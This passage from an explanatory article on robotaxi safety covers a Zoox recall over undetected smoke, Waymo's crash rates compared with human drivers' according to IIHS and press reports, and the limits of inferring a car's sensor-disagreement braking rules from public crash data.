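A later Zoox recall concerns smoke, which is hard to classify as an obstacle. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Firefighters had not yet blocked the road with cones. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because the software may not detect heavy smoke. Zoox left the cause field blank in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), so it's unclear what each sensor detected. Dense smoke weakens both camera images and lidar returns, so this may have been a common-cause failure, but that is an inference from physics.

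### Waymo's crash record

Single cases show that an error can happen, but fleet statistics are the only public evidence of how much harm such errors do overall. Waymo has the largest driverless fleet that publishes its mileage. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

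Waymo's previous count, at about 220 million miles, gives more detail on severe crashes. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) cites 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo estimates that its cars have been in 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. If 47 crashes is a 94 per cent reduction, human drivers would have had about 50 and Waymo about three. Three crashes is a small sample, so from chance alone the true reduction could be anywhere between about 82 and 99 per cent.

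Waymo calculated these figures itself, but an independent study had similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, uses the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The researchers removed duplicates, crashes with the automation switched off, and incidents that weren't really crashes. Human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police, whereas companies report even scrapes. To make the two comparable, the researchers kept only the 22 per cent of 736 crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported.

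Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco suggests that surroundings greatly affect crash rates, even among cars built by the same company.

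The study also found 85 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes. This category includes collisions with fixed objects, so it comes closer than the others to measuring missed obstacles. It is still a rough measure, because a car can hit a kerb it has detected.

IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo, because companies have to report their crashes but not their driverless mileage, which only Waymo volunteers. Cruise had 50 crashes that people would probably have reported, and Zoox had 10. Axios concludes that there is no common standard for comparing safety claims. Even Waymo's own figures differ depending on which crashes are counted. It has 94 per cent fewer serious crashes, a 17-fold improvement, but 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, less than a sixfold one. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) is more sceptical than IIHS and answers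 the question in its title with "We don't know".

### What crashes from behind can reveal

A car that often brakes needlessly should be hit from behind more often, but a high share of such hits is weak evidence of needless braking, because the share also rises when a car avoids other kinds of crash. Uber's test cars seem to fit the pattern of needless braking, since two-thirds of their recorded crashes and incidents were hits from behind. But suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them hits from behind. A self-driving car that has the same 20 but avoids 80 per cent of the others would have 36 crashes. Hits from behind would make up 56 per cent of its crashes, compared with 20 per cent for human drivers, even though it was hit from behind no more often.

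A useful comparison therefore needs the number of such crashes per mile on the same kinds of road, and it must separate cars that braked from cars that were already stopped. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from September 2026, in which a passenger car hit a Waymo from behind while it waited at a red light in Atlanta. A passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury. The crash provides no evidence about needless braking, but it would still be included in a count of all rear-end crashes.

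Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* is more careful because it examines the crash reports one at a time. It covers 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, over probably more than 100 million miles. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. That is good evidence about fault, but a driver who follows too closely is at fault even if the car ahead stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there. Readers can't judge whether the braking was needless without knowing why the Waymo slowed down, and for that they have to rely on reports the company writes itself.

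### What outsiders can infer about a braking rule

Fleet data can put an upper limit on the total harm from a company's braking decisions. If Waymo's injury crash rate is 82 per cent below the human rate, then all its injury crashes, including those that follow needless stops or missed detections, amount to 18 per cent of the human rate. Waymo's rule for sensor disagreements, whatever it is, has not caused enough crashes to cancel the cars' other advantages in the conditions where they have driven.

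The cars have driven too few miles to confirm limits as strict as those in BMW's example. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 270 million miles take 13.5 million hours. Even if no one had died because a car missed an obstacle, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that such deaths happen less than once in 4.5 million hours. BMW's example allows one death in a billion hours for a single type of hazard, a limit about 220 times stricter.

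Needless braking is also hard to detect in crash counts. The earlier limit of one needless emergency stop in 20,000 hours would allow such a fleet 675 stops, which would cause about 14 crashes under the same guesses about following drivers. At the rate IIHS found, a fleet with Waymo's record would have about 350 crashes that people would report over the same distance, and an outsider would have to pick out the 14 among them. A fleet that exceeded the limit tenfold would have about 135 crashes from needless braking and might stand out.

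The company has far more data, because its cars log all 675 stops. NHTSA used this kind of data in the Zoox case. Zoox supplied its hard-braking events, and the agency found a fourth collision that Zoox had not been obliged to report. Crash comparisons also leave out injuries from hard braking without a collision, like those of the test drivers.

Rules for handling sensor disagreement are hard to judge, mainly because companies don't publish how often their sensors disagree. The same crash rate could come from a car with very good sensors that brakes when any one of them detects an obstacle, a car that waits for two sensors to agree, or a car whose trained network weighs the sensors in ways nobody has written down. Waymo has changed its sensors and software over the years, so its total mixes several designs. Its cars also drove most of these miles on city streets, since it opened freeway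 rides to the public only in November 2025. The record therefore offers little evidence about high speeds, where a sudden stop is most dangerous and the choice of rule matters most.

A company could make its rule for sensor disagreements much easier to judge by publishing, for each million miles, how often only one sensor type reported an obstacle in the lane, how hard the car braked, and how often the obstacle proved to be real. People would have to review at least a sample of recordings to get the third figure, which would supply the probability p used in the earlier braking threshold. Regulators can ask for such data without new laws, as NHTSA did when it asked Tesla for its counts of correct and false detections, but companies can request that their answers stay confidential. Federal crash reports contain no comparable data, because companies don't have to report a needless stop that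 causes no crash.
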